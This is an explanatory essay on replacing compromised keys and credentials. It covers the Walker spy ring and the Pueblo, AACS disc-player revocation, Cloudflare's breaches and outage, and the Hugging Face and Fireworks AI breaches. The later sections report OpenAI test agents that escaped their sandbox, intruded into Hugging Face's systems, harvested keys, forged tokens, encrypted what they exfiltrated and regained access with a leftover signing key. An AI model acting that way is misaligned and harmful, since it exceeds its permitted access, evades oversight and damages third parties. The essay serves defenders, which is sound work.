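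Smith compares this with the German navy in the Second World War, which never seriously doubted its Enigma cipher machine although Britain was reading its messages. The German service that investigated the suspicions was also responsible for the ciphers, and he thinks NSA may have had the same bias towards trusting its own systems. He adds that changing ciphers across a whole navy is so expensive that people have a motive to believe it is unnecessary. This is partly conjecture about what officials were thinking, but it fits the sequence of events, in which investigators tended to exhaust every other explanation before doubting the ciphers.

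The KGB may also have taken care not to give Walker away. Solomatin later said the KGB told North Vietnam little of what it learned from him, and only in general terms. Kalugin maintained that the North Vietnamese did benefit. If Solomatin was right, looking for signs of foreknowledge in Vietnam, as NSA had done for the tactical codes, would not have revealed the leak.

Walker's former wife, Barbara, exposed the ring. She had found classified documents within a year of his first visit to the embassy, and he had admitted what he was doing. She told the FBI in November 1984, after they had divorced. The agent who interviewed her noted that she was drinking, judged her story not worth following up and sent in a report, which the Boston office filed. A month later a supervisor found it during a routine check of inactive files and forwarded it to Norfolk. The FBI opened an investigation in February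 1985, tapped Walker's telephones and arrested him on 20 May, after he had left 127 classified documents at a hiding place. The documents came from the aircraft carrier Nimitz, where his son Michael was a clerk.

### How much the Soviet Union read

The Navy's first estimate was again reassuring. A month after the arrests, its senior officer, Admiral James Watkins, said it had the problem "bounded". Later that summer, Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer who had just defected, told the FBI that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages.

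Yurchenko's figure is probably second-hand, because he was not a codebreaker and the KGB had told him about the case so that he could investigate how the Americans caught Walker. Smith thinks the figure falls well short of the number of messages the Soviet Union could have read, and the traffic figures from the Pueblo investigation support him. At the November 1967 rate, the eight general broadcasts alone would have carried a million messages in about 15 months, and the ring operated for more than 17 years.

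The KGB planned only two deliveries a year, so much of what it read was old, and many messages must have lost their tactical value before anyone deciphered them. Walker claimed that he sold mostly expired lists, which the Navy guarded less closely, and that the KGB advised him to avoid future ones. USNI News suspects that few commentators believe him, and he had reason to play down the harm. But if he was telling the truth, most of his keys worked like the old cards on the Pueblo, in that the KGB matched them with recordings it already had.

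Old messages could still do lasting damage. Smith thinks the worst damage came from what the Soviet navy learned from them about its own technical inferiority and the next generation of American weapons and sensors. Solomatin, on the Soviet side, similarly believed that Walker's material gradually helped the KGB understand how the American military thought.

### Whether Moscow prompted the capture

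North Korea captured a KW-7 less than a month after Walker delivered a list for the machine. Some people have concluded that Moscow arranged the capture. According to Crypto Museum, Kalugin suggested in his book *Spymaster* that it may have happened because the Russians wanted to study equipment described in Walker's documents. A 1999 television documentary used an interview with him to make the stronger claim that North Korea attacked at Soviet request, solely to obtain a working KW-7. Christensen's *Review of Act of War* quotes the crew's association as saying that its members were astonished by this conclusion.

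American officials had similar suspicions in 1968, though they did not know about Walker. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, believed that Moscow had at least known of the attack in advance. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, suggested that the Russians wanted the ship's electronics. Yet by 28 January the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department had concluded in a joint memorandum that North Korea "apparently acted independently", according to Prados and Cheevers.

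Soviet records support that conclusion. Radchenko's *The Soviet Union and the North Korean Seizure of the USS Pueblo* reports that the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, complained to North Korea's ambassador that Moscow had learned of the capture only from the press. In April 1968 the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told a closed meeting that the capture was unusually harsh by international standards. He also complained that North Korea was telling Moscow nothing about its talks with the Americans over the crew. The Soviet ambassador in Washington had to get the transcripts from the Americans.

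The capture also went against Soviet interests, and a cipher machine would hardly have made up for that. Soviet ships spied off American coasts on the understanding that neither side would attack the other's vessels. North Korea also had a defence treaty with Moscow, which its leader, Kim Il Sung, invoked on 31 January in case the Americans attacked. Days before the capture, Kim's commandos had tried and failed to kill South Korea's president. Radchenko, in *We will fight them to the last man*, thinks Kim had his own motives and most likely wanted to raise tension in Korea to strengthen his hold on power.

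These records cannot rule out a secret request from the KGB, because only a handful of its officers knew about Walker and Brezhnev would not have mentioned him at a party meeting. But if the KGB made such a request, either it risked war with the United States without telling Premier Kosygin, or Kosygin complained to the North Koreans about an attack he knew his own government had requested. There were also safer ways to get a KW-7, since American forces were losing them in Vietnam. The motive Kalugin supplies does not show that anyone made the request.

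Within two days of the capture, North Korea sent an aircraft to Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship, according to USNI News. An extract from Jack Cheevers's book *Act of War* on Station HYPO cites NSA sources who said that North Korea let Soviet technicians examine the material immediately. This fits either account, because the Soviet Union had every reason to inspect the material whether or not it had asked for it. North Korea probably acted alone, and the KGB was lucky to already have someone supplying it with keys.

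### The two conditions for replacing keys

Replacing captured keys requires an accurate list of what the adversary took. In January 1968 officials based their list on what the Pueblo was supposed to be carrying, which was accurate enough for the current keys but badly wrong for the expired ones. The mistake led to a review but exposed no new messages, because no one would use an expired key again. The same mistake about a key still in force would have been worse, because its other holders would have kept using it.

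The replacement key also has to travel through a distribution channel that the adversary does not control. If an inventory is corrected late, as NSA's was, some of the damage can still be repaired. But if a spy handles the keys, the adversary gets each replacement too, and changing them more often does not help. The Pentagon eventually developed key lists that copying machines could not reproduce, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, but Walker had used a camera to copy keys.

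## Shutting out one device without re-keying the rest: disc players in 2007

After North Korea captured the Pueblo, every other holder of its current machine keys had to stop using them, because they all used the same key list or card. Cryptographers have since designed systems that let the owner expel one holder while the others keep using their keys. One such system is AACS (Advanced Access Content System), the copy protection on HD DVD and Blu-ray, which were rival formats for high-definition film discs in 2007. That year, hackers published keys they had taken from a software player, and the film industry used AACS's ability to expel a holder for the first time.

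### The cost of expelling one holder

Suppose n holders share a key and an adversary captures one of them. The network's owner has to send a new key to the other n − 1. Encrypting it under the old key would let the captor read it too. So each holder also needs an individual key that it shares only with the owner, and the owner encrypts the new shared key once under each remaining holder's individual key. With 1,024 holders, expelling one takes 1,023 encrypted copies.

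Two groups independently found a more efficient method: Wong, Gouda and Lam (1998), in *Secure Group Communications Using Key Graphs*, and Wallner, Harder and Agee (1999), in *Key Management for Multicast*. The second group worked at NSA, which also funded part of the first group's research. Both arranged the holders as the leaves of a tree, where each branching point has its own key, shared by all the holders below it and nobody else. In the simplest version, every branch splits in two, so a holder has its individual key, a key it shares with its neighbour, a key for its group of four, and so on up to the key at the top, which everyone has and which encrypts the messages.

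Wallner and colleagues work through a network of 16 in which the owner expels holder 11. That holder knew four shared keys, for holders 11–12, 9–12, 9–16 and the whole network. The owner replaces them from the bottom up:

- The new key for the pair goes only to holder 12, under 12's individual key.
- The new key for the group of four goes out twice, once under the new pair key and once under the key that holders 9 and 10 share.
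- The new keys for the group of eight and for the whole network also go out twice each, once for each half of the group.

That makes seven encrypted keys instead of 15. A binary tree of n holders has log₂(n) levels, so expelling one holder takes 2·log₂(n) − 1 encrypted keys. For 1,024 holders, that is 2 × 10 − 1 = 19, compared with 1,023 without the tree. Each doubling of the number of holders adds two keys, so 131,072 holders require 33.

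The drawback is that each of the 1,024 holders stores 11 keys instead of two. A tree with more branches at each point is shallower, so each holder stores fewer keys. Wong and colleagues built a key server, tested it with up to 8,192 clients and found that about four branches worked best. With a four-way tree, expelling one of 1,024 holders still takes 19 encrypted keys, but each holder stores only six.

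### Devices that cannot update their keys

A key tree works only if every remaining holder receives and stores its replacement keys. A holder that is switched off during the change cannot read the network's later messages. A key tree therefore won't work for ordinary disc players, which are switched off most of the time and may never connect to anything except a television. A player has only the keys installed at the factory and whatever is on the disc being played.

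*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) describes a method for such devices, called subset difference. The keys inside the devices never change. The owner encrypts each film with a fresh key and puts several encrypted copies of that key on the disc, each readable by a different group of players. To expel a player, the owner chooses groups that together include every player except that one.

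Each group consists of all the players under one branching point of a tree, minus all those under some lower point. With 1,024 players, the owner can exclude only player 5 by using one group that contains everyone else. Excluding players 5 and 300 takes three groups: players 1–256 without player 5, players 257–512 without player 300, and players 513–1,024. Excluding r players never takes more than 2r − 1 groups, and in simulations it took about 1.25r on average.

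Each player belongs to thousands of possible groups and could not easily store a separate key for each. A scheme that Wallner and colleagues considered and rejected helps to explain the solution. In it, each holder stores one secret for every other holder, but not its own. To expel holder 20, the owner announces the number, and everyone else combines the current key with secret 20 to make a new one. This takes only one message, but each of 1,024 holders has to store 1,023 secrets. Two expelled holders can also get back in by swapping secrets, because each has the one the other lacks.

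Naor and colleagues keep the idea that a device should hold every secret except those that would let it into a group that excludes it, but they compress the secrets. For each branching point they choose a random label and feed it to a function that is easy to run forwards and infeasible to reverse. The function outputs a label for the left branch, a label for the right branch, and the key for the group that leaves out everything under that point. Anyone with a label can compute all the labels below it, but none above. Each player receives the labels of the points just off its own path down the tree. From these it can compute the key of any group that includes it, but not the key of a group that leaves it out, because that requires a label on its own path. Expelled players cannot read the film even if they pool their labels.

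In a system of n players, each player has to store ½(log₂ n)² + ½ log₂ n + 1 labels. For 1,024 players, that is 50 + 5 + 1 = 56 labels each.

| Method | Encrypted keys needed to expel one of 1,024 | Secrets each holder stores | Do the other holders have to update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key, plus an individual key for each holder | 1,023 | 2 | Yes |
| Binary key tree | 19 | 11 | Yes |
| Subset difference | 1 | 56 | No |

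The figures for encrypted keys are not directly comparable. The owner of a key tree sends the 19 keys once, whereas with subset difference every later disc has to carry the encrypted keys for all the expulsions so far. Space on the disc therefore limits how many devices the owner can exclude, but the limit is high. DVD Audio discs reserved 3 megabytes for this purpose, enough to exclude about 10,000 devices under the scheme then in use. Naor and colleagues calculated that subset difference could exclude 250,000 in the same space, partly because the owner can cut off all of a manufacturer's devices as one branch.

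### How AACS identified players

AACS used a subset-difference tree. The AACS Licensing Administrator (AACS LA), whose members included Sony, Toshiba, Walt Disney and Warner Bros., issued the keys and decided which players to revoke. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) covered the system on its blog, Freedom to Tinker, mostly in posts by the computer scientists Edward Felten and Alex Halderman.

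According to CITP's *AACS* (2007), each player had a few hundred device keys, from which it could compute billions of processing keys. The disc carried several copies of the key to the film (the title key), each encrypted under a different processing key. The player found a copy it could open, computed the right processing key, decrypted the title key and then decrypted the film. A stolen title key opens only one film, CITP explained, while a player's stolen device keys open every disc that the player can.

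One of the blog's readers worked out the tree's dimensions. It had room for 2³¹ players, or about two billion, but the designers had divided it into 512 smaller trees of about four million each. This cut each player's storage to 253 device keys, roughly half as many as an undivided tree would need, but it also meant that every disc had to carry at least 512 encrypted copies of its title key.

AACS LA weakened this arrangement by using the same 512 processing keys on every disc. Each player could compute exactly one of them, and publishing any one opened all the discs on sale. AACS LA also learned very little about the source of the leak, since the key narrowed the search only to 0.2% of possible players. CITP pointed out that AACS LA could have used different sets of processing keys on different discs, so that one leaked key would have opened fewer of them. A reader objected that these keys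 were for distribution and that AACS had a separate mechanism for tracing leaks. That was true, but CITP had not seen a disc that used the tracing mechanism.

### From the first leak to the second

In December 2006 a hacker known as muslix64 showed how to extract the keys to individual films. On 11 February 2007 another hacker, arnezami, extracted and published a processing key from a software player that unlocked every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then available. Slashdot's *AACS Device Key Found* (2007) reported on 24 February that a third hacker, ATARI Vampire, had found a player's device key. InfoWorld's *HD DVD Blu-ray protection in question after attacks* identified the player as Corel's WinDVD.

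AACS LA could have shut WinDVD out of new discs straight away, but this would also have shut out paying customers, who depended on the same keys as the hackers. In CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), Felten called this too much collateral damage. So Corel first issued new software, on 6 April, with new device keys that were harder to find. AACS LA announced that it had expired the old keys and that customers could update their players before discs carrying the revocation went on sale.

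Contemporary reports give different dates for those discs. InfoWorld expected HD DVDs issued after 23 April to reject the old software and to be in shops the following week. But CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), written on 18 May, said the first discs to exclude the leaked keys would go on sale on 22 May. The April date was probably when factories began preparing discs with the revocation. By CITP's date, the revocation reached shops 100 days after arnezami published the processing key and 87 days after the news of the device key.

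People who got the new discs early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer opened them. But on 17 May, five days before the official release, SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, updated its AnyDVD program to copy them. TV Technology's *Latest AACS copy protection for HD home video already cracked* reported that the program worked on a set of the *Matrix* films that had shipped early. On 23 May, one day after the official release, an anonymous reader posted a new processing key in a comment on Freedom to Tinker, where anyone could look it up. By 31 May security sites had picked up the news, and HITB's *Latest AACS Processing Key released* (2007) noted that the key would open all the newly released discs.

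### Discs that were already on sale

Revocation protected only discs pressed afterwards. A disc sold in January 2007 still carried its title key encrypted under the processing key that arnezami published in February, and the factory could not alter discs already sold, just as a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. Schneier noted in *More AACS Cracking* (2007) that both formats had been designed to recover security for future movies. The old discs stayed exposed, like the messages the Navy had sent in November 1967, but an eavesdropper had to have recorded those messages, whereas anyone could buy the discs.

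Corel warned customers that they needed its update to watch discs they already owned as well as new ones. The likely reason is a separate safeguard in the disc drive. According to *WinDVD new keys* (jmac698, 2007), the drive had to remember the latest list of revoked software it had read from any disc. Once a customer inserted a new disc, the drive would refuse to work with the old version of WinDVD, even to play an old film. A hacker with the published key and a tool that did not rely on WinDVD could still copy that film.

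Even the new discs were safe only until someone obtained a working key. If a hacker took six months to extract one, it would open every film released in that time, because the same group of players could read them all. Naor and colleagues had described a similar weakness, in which an expelled user keeps recording transmissions and later obtains a valid key that decrypts them all. They proposed treating every unassigned identity as already revoked, so that a key issued later cannot open earlier transmissions. This does not help against a key from a player that was already in use when the discs came out.

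A delay can still help a film studio, because many people buy a film when it first comes out. The value of revocation therefore depends on how long each round lasts.

### Why the hackers were faster

AACS LA's licence required it to give manufacturers 90 days' notice before revoking their keys, so that they could update their products. CITP also blamed the delay on the time needed to rewrite the software. New keys are quick to issue, but if Corel had changed nothing else, the hackers could have found them by repeating the same steps. One reader disagreed, arguing that commercial tools made it easy to disguise a program and that the delay came from coordinating studios, software firms and disc factories. A better contract would not have removed the delay entirely, since preparing discs and shipping them to shops would take at least several weeks by CITP's estimate.

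In April Felten guessed that hackers would extract keys from the new software within about three weeks. If they took three weeks every time and AACS LA took 90 days to respond, discs on sale would be secure for 21 days out of every 111, just under a fifth of the time. Felten thought that if hackers needed only a few weeks, AACS LA would be nearly as well off leaving the leaked keys valid.

Events did not really test the guess about WinDVD, because SlySoft apparently did not need to break the new version. CITP thought SlySoft had already extracted a key from a different player, kept it secret, and switched to it after AACS LA revoked all the keys it knew about. A company with several keys in reserve could release them one at a time and reduce the secure period to nothing. Like the Navy with John Walker, AACS LA could not revoke a stolen key until it knew about the theft.

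AACS LA could at least find out which player had leaked. It could make test discs that only half of all players could read, see whether AnyDVD opened them, and halve the group again. With two billion possible identities, 31 tests would be enough. But each answer led to another 90-day wait, during which the discs in the shops could still be copied.

Later rounds varied in length. Hackers cracked a version released in April 2008 within five days, but the key to a version from around September 2008 seems not to have appeared until March 2009. A revocation could therefore delay hackers for months, but AACS LA could not know in advance whether it would.

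Michael Ayers, who chaired AACS LA's business group, told InfoWorld that the attacks were all "attacks on individual players" and not on AACS itself. He was right about the mathematics, since nobody had found a flaw in the subset-difference method. But this did little to protect the studios, because the keys of any one player that AACS LA had not revoked would open every disc. North Korea could not repeat its capture of the Pueblo at will, but a hacker could break into a player program on a home computer, wait for the update and start again with better tools.

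### A separate identity for every device

All these methods require the owner to give each device secrets that no other device has before the first theft, usually in the factory, and to record which device has which. Wallner and colleagues note that this matters most for holders that can only receive, because they cannot exchange the messages that would otherwise create an individual key. The ships that received the Navy's broadcasts were in this position, and they had only one shared key for each broadcast.

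AACS had enough identities to give every player in the world its own, but every copy of the same version of WinDVD had the same device keys. When a hacker extracted them from one copy, AACS LA had to revoke the keys for every copy. EFF, a digital rights group, quoted the *Los Angeles Times* reporter Jon Healey, who called the revocation of software "a blunt instrument" because it affected every user of WinDVD and PowerDVD, whether or not they had copied anything. If the makers of software players had given each copy its own keys, AACS LA could have revoked only the hacker's. It would not have had to make all of Corel's customers update, and it might not have had to wait 90 days.

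Several of CITP's readers doubted that this would have worked for long. Players of the same model share a design, so a method that extracts the keys from one will extract them from the next. AACS LA could revoke the first player without affecting anyone else, but the hacker could then buy another and publish its keys. Eventually AACS LA would have to choose between revoking hacked players one by one and revoking the whole model. With subset difference, revoking a whole model takes little disc space, since the model can occupy a single branch of the tree, but every owner of that model would need an update or a new player.

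Separate keys would still have shifted much of the burden from customers to the hacker. One extraction of a shared key forced thousands of customers to update. If each player had its own keys, the hacker would lose a player, and the work of opening it, with each revocation, while honest customers would be unaffected until AACS LA gave up on the model. How soon that happened would depend on whether the manufacturer could repair the flaw in players it had already sold.

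## Replacing some credentials or all of them: Cloudflare and Hugging Face

Unlike the makers of software disc players, companies that run online services usually give each program its own credential and can disable one without affecting the others. After a break-in, the hard part is deciding which of several thousand credentials to replace. Cloudflare, which carries and protects website traffic, faced this decision twice in the autumn of 2023, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, faced it in July 2026.

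### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

On 18 October 2023 Cloudflare discovered an attack that it traced to Okta, a company that manages employees' logins for other businesses. Someone had broken into Okta and obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare soon announced, in a post that SecuritySenses republished, that quick detection and response had contained the attack. It meant to replace all of the exposed credentials but missed four of the thousands.

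*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Cloudflare executives Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, lists the four credentials as one token and three service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than people. The token gave remote access to the Atlassian software that held Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug reports and source code. One account had administrator rights over the bug tracker, another could reach the source code, and the third gave access to a separate cloud environment with no customer data. Staff had not rotated the credentials because they mistakenly believed they were unused.

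That was a poor reason to leave them alone, because disabling a credential that really is unused breaks nothing. American officials had made a similar mistake about the Pueblo's keys, but those keys had expired, while Cloudflare's four credentials still worked.

The intruder began trying the stolen credentials on 14 November, 27 days after Cloudflare discovered the Okta breach. The intruder could not get in through Cloudflare's Okta login or its customer dashboard, but the next day used the token and the administrator account to get into the Atlassian software. On 16 November the intruder created a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's, as a way back in if Cloudflare disabled the stolen one. The intruder opened 36 of about two million bug-tracker tickets and 202 of 194,100 wiki pages. The subjects of the tickets included rotating secrets and Cloudflare's response to the Okta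 breach.

An automatic alert reached the security team at 16:00 GMT on 23 November, two minutes after the intruder had added the stolen account to an administrator group. Staff disabled that account at 16:35 and the intruder's own account at 17:23. The next day they removed a remote-control program that the intruder had installed. Rotating the four missed credentials would no longer have been enough to keep the intruder out, because the intruder's own account and the remote-control program provided two other ways in.

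Cloudflare did not say how many thousands of credentials it had rotated in October. Even if the total was only 2,000, it had replaced 99.8% of them.

### Why Cloudflare then rotated everything

On 27 November, Cloudflare assigned much of its technical staff, including people outside the security team, to a project called Code Red. They rotated all of the company's more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. The intruder had tried and failed to get into a server at a new data centre in São Paulo, so Cloudflare sent the equipment there back to its manufacturers. The manufacturers found nothing wrong, but Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway. The main effort ended on 5 January, after 39 days.

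Cloudflare's logs showed that the intruder had got into only the Atlassian software and the separate cloud environment, which did not require such a large response. But the pages and files the intruder chose were mostly about how the global network was built and managed, which suggested a search for a deeper foothold. Prince and colleagues explain that they wanted to prevent one even if they had "overlooked something from our log files".

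The intruder had made archives of 76 code repositories on the Atlassian server. Cloudflare could not tell whether the intruder had copied them off the server, so it assumed they had been stolen. Engineers searched the repositories for embedded secrets and replaced the ones they found, including strongly encrypted ones.

CrowdStrike, a security firm that Cloudflare hired to investigate independently, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, so the intruder had probably never touched most of the 5,000 credentials. But Cloudflare started replacing them long before CrowdStrike finished, and it had just seen an intruder get in with four credentials it had failed to replace.

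Cloudflare was also right to remove the intruder first, on 24 November, and begin the mass rotation three days later, because an intruder who still has access may be able to read the new credentials too, as John Walker read the Navy's new key lists.

### The outage of March 2025

Any rotation of a credential can break the service that uses it. Jones's *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* describes how one rotation disabled much of R2, Cloudflare's service for storing customers' files. R2's front end receives customers' requests and needs a credential to reach the storage system behind it.

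To rotate this credential, engineers create a new one while the old one still works, install the new one in the front end, and then delete the old one. On 21 March they created the new credential at 19:49 GMT. When they installed it half an hour later, they left out the part of the command that names the production environment, so the credential went to a development copy of the front end. They did not notice, and at 20:37 they deleted the old credential, which the production front end was still using.

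The deletion took time to spread through the storage system, so the errors began an hour later and built up gradually. The engineers suspected the storage system was slow to recognise the new credential. They created another and, at 22:30, installed it in the same wrong place. At 22:36 they found the mistake in the production system's release history, and at 22:45 they fixed it.

For one hour and seven minutes, every attempt to write to R2 failed, along with about 35% of attempts to read from it, but Cloudflare lost no data. Fewer reads failed because Cloudflare keeps temporary copies of popular files elsewhere. The failure spread to other services that store their files in R2, so customers could not upload images or video, and live video went down.

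This was a routine rotation of one credential, and nobody was in a hurry. After a break-in, staff may have to rotate thousands of credentials, with less time to check each one. If one rotation in 1,000 goes wrong, 5,000 rotations produce five failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A company that rotates everything should expect to break something, though the true failure rate could be much lower and most failures would affect something smaller than a worldwide storage service.

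Cloudflare's main remedy was to have the front end record the last few characters of the credential it is using. Engineers must now see the new credential in the storage system's logs before they delete the old one. They must also use a release tool that enforces the choice of environment, and at least two people must check the change. After two global outages in November and December 2025, Cloudflare completed broader work on safer configuration changes and revised its emergency procedures.

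Keeping the old and new credentials valid during the change prevents outages, but after a theft it also keeps the thief's copy valid. The Navy instead stopped using the Pueblo's machine keys before it had replaced them all. A company can choose separately for each credential. If an intruder is using one, it makes sense to disable it immediately and accept the interruption, while a credential that is only at risk can usually wait for a careful changeover.

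### What the OpenAI models reached at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Models working as agents escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems through weaknesses in how the company processes uploaded datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

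The agents opened little that belonged to customers. The summary in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, lists five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test and some records of searches. The agents went much further into the company's own systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that they ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They could also have changed Hugging Face's source code, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company found no unauthorised changes.

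The most important loss for the decision about rotation was a single stored object containing 136 keys. The agents got all of them by reading the object once. One key let machines join Hugging Face's private network, which runs on Tailscale's software. According to Tailscale, the agents used that key to add 181 machines of their own.

Another credential opened a connector that managed several clusters of servers. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells access-control software, explains that Hugging Face had used one connector credential with full administrator rights for all these clusters. The agents used it to gain control of two clusters within a second, then reached most of the others. A shared credential has the same weakness as the Navy's broadcast keys, and its owner cannot tell which cluster has used it.

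The agents also took a signing key. Some services accept any token that carries a valid digital signature, so whoever has the signing key can make new tokens. Revoking one forged token achieves little, because the thief can make another. Delinea points out that a forged token looks exactly like a genuine one, so the only remedy is to replace the signing key. Teams tend to put this off because every service that depends on the key has to change at the same time. Hugging Face replaced its key, and the only forged tokens it observed were used to read the agents' own private datasets.

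Hugging Face said in its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had revoked and rotated the affected credentials and tokens. It had also rebuilt the compromised servers and begun "a broader precautionary rotation of secrets". The notice mentioned "several credentials", and the timeline of 27 July first revealed the store of 136 keys.

Hugging Face also advised all its users to rotate their access tokens. The advice was justified because, according to OpenAI, the agents had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset before entering Hugging Face's production systems. A company can disable its users' tokens, but only the users can install new ones in their own programs.

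### How AI analysis mapped the exposed credentials

While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had been using as a base. The staff matched these logs with Hugging Face's records and recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, far too many to read by hand in the time available.

So they gave the log to their own AI agents, which reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

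The intruding agents had split up, compressed and encrypted much of what they sent, so a simple scan of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, according to noze. Hugging Face found the rest after reproducing the encryption key. If Hugging Face had rotated only the secrets from the first scan, the other 75% would have kept working.

The staff had first tried commercial AI models that run on their developers' servers. To analyse the log, they had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safety filters blocked. The filters could not tell whether someone sending an attack command wanted to understand it or use it. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

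This also avoided sending the logs, which were full of stolen credentials, to an outside provider. That would have given one more company a copy of the credentials, possibly before Hugging Face had disabled them all. Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach* reports that OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions. That should reduce the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have to send its logs outside the company.

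Some of the evidence was also misleading. Rob Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), wrote for SANS, a security training organisation, that the agents had left test code all over the systems. Responders could not tell this code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, so Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee thinks this is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that may be partly imaginary, and the same reasoning applies to credentials.

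Hugging Face's list had one outside check. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to rotate them. Hugging Face had already rotated two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this is how OpenAI found out that its models were responsible. The match is encouraging, but two credentials are a small sample.

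Hugging Face kept correcting its account of the incident after 27 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists changes to the length of the campaign, the description of the datasets and the role of other companies. None of these changes affected the credentials, but they show how long it can take to read a log correctly, and a company has to start rotating credentials long before then.

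### When logs are good enough

A company can reasonably rotate only the credentials that its logs show an intruder took, provided the logs are complete and trustworthy. Otherwise, it should rotate everything the intruder could have reached.

Few logs meet that standard. To do so, logs must cover every system the intruder entered, for the whole period, and the intruder must not have been able to alter them. They must also record when someone reads a credential, not only when someone uses it. Logs often miss reads because many programs keep their credentials in environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Delinea notes that these have no audit trail. If an intruder has run code on a machine, the owner should assume that every credential stored this way has been stolen.

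Hugging Face had retrieved only some of the agents' records and had decoded most, but not all, of what they sent, so by this rule it was right to begin a wider rotation. In November 2023, Cloudflare did more than the rule required, since its logs and access controls both indicated that most of its production credentials had been out of the attacker's reach.

The strongest objection to rotating selectively is that nobody notices an omission until someone exploits it. An unnecessary rotation takes some work and may cause an outage. Cloudflare missed four credentials, which led to a second break-in and 39 days of emergency work. The comparison is a little unfair because Cloudflare chose to do most of that work as a precaution, but it would have had no reason to do so if it had disabled the four credentials in October.

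A different objection to complete rotation is that it also depends on a list. In October, Cloudflare set out to replace every credential that the Okta breach had exposed, but it failed because staff made exceptions for four. An order to rotate every credential in the company would have failed in the same way if staff had made the same exceptions. People who fear causing an outage will also look for reasons to leave a credential alone.

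Secrets also turn up in places that a credential inventory doesn't cover. In 2023 Cloudflare searched its bug reports for passwords that employees had pasted in. Later, in the Salesloft Drift breach, an intruder stole the text of Cloudflare customers' support cases. Any password that a customer had included in a case would not have been on a list of Cloudflare's own credentials.

If a service uses signed tokens, its owner can revoke all of them without a complete list by replacing the signing key and rejecting the old one. Any legitimate program that staff forgot will also stop working, but its users will complain, and staff can then issue it a new token.

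In practice the two approaches work best in sequence. Cloudflare disabled the account that the intruder was using within 35 minutes and spent weeks on the rest. Hugging Face dealt with the affected credentials first and then widened the rotation. This order lets a company act quickly on the few credentials it knows are stolen and any accounts the intruder has created, and still check each of the others properly before deleting the old version. But a stolen credential missing from the first batch may stay valid for weeks, so the credentials that give the most access should come next.

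Companies can also reduce the number of credentials they would need to rotate. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* recommends issuing fewer secrets and not storing large batches together. Tailscale suggests credentials that expire quickly, or a guarded intermediary that adds the credential to each request so that the program never holds it. Both companies sell security products, but the advice is sound. A credential that expires within hours limits the damage from a theft, as the Navy's daily keys did.

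Giving credentials short lifetimes does not help if the thief can make new ones, as OpenAI found on its own network. On 5 July, before the intrusion at Hugging Face, it discovered that agents had taken over an internal server that supplied software packages. It took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 19 July, after OpenAI had restored the service, agents running on a different model found a copy of the server's signing key that earlier agents had left in storage. The server still accepted that key, so they used it to make themselves a new administrator token.

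## The Fireworks AI breach and its customers

Cloudflare and Hugging Face could replace most of their stolen credentials themselves. In October 2026, however, an intruder took API keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. Only the customers or the services that had issued the keys could disable them, and the customers did not all hear about the breach at the same time.

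### A company with other companies' keys

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). It mainly sells access to models whose weights are public, so customers can use them without buying hardware.

Customers can also use Fireworks to evaluate a model by running it on test questions and scoring the answers. An evaluation job may need to reach a customer's other systems, for example to fetch the questions or to have a second model grade the answers. Customers therefore stored API keys and tokens with Fireworks, which passed them to the jobs as environment variables. As at Hugging Face, an intruder who could run or inspect the jobs could read the keys and tokens.

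Like the Pueblo, Fireworks had the keys to many networks in one place. Unlike the Navy's ships, each customer had its own keys, so the theft of one customer's key did not force the others to replace theirs. But the Navy could order every holder of a key to stop using it the next day, while Fireworks could disable only its own credentials. For the rest, it had to work out whose secrets the intruder had seen, tell those customers and wait for them to act.

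### Two intrusions and a revised notice

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and it began containing the intrusion. In its first notice, published early that month, it reported that the intruder had accessed the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. At that point it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or requests, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026).

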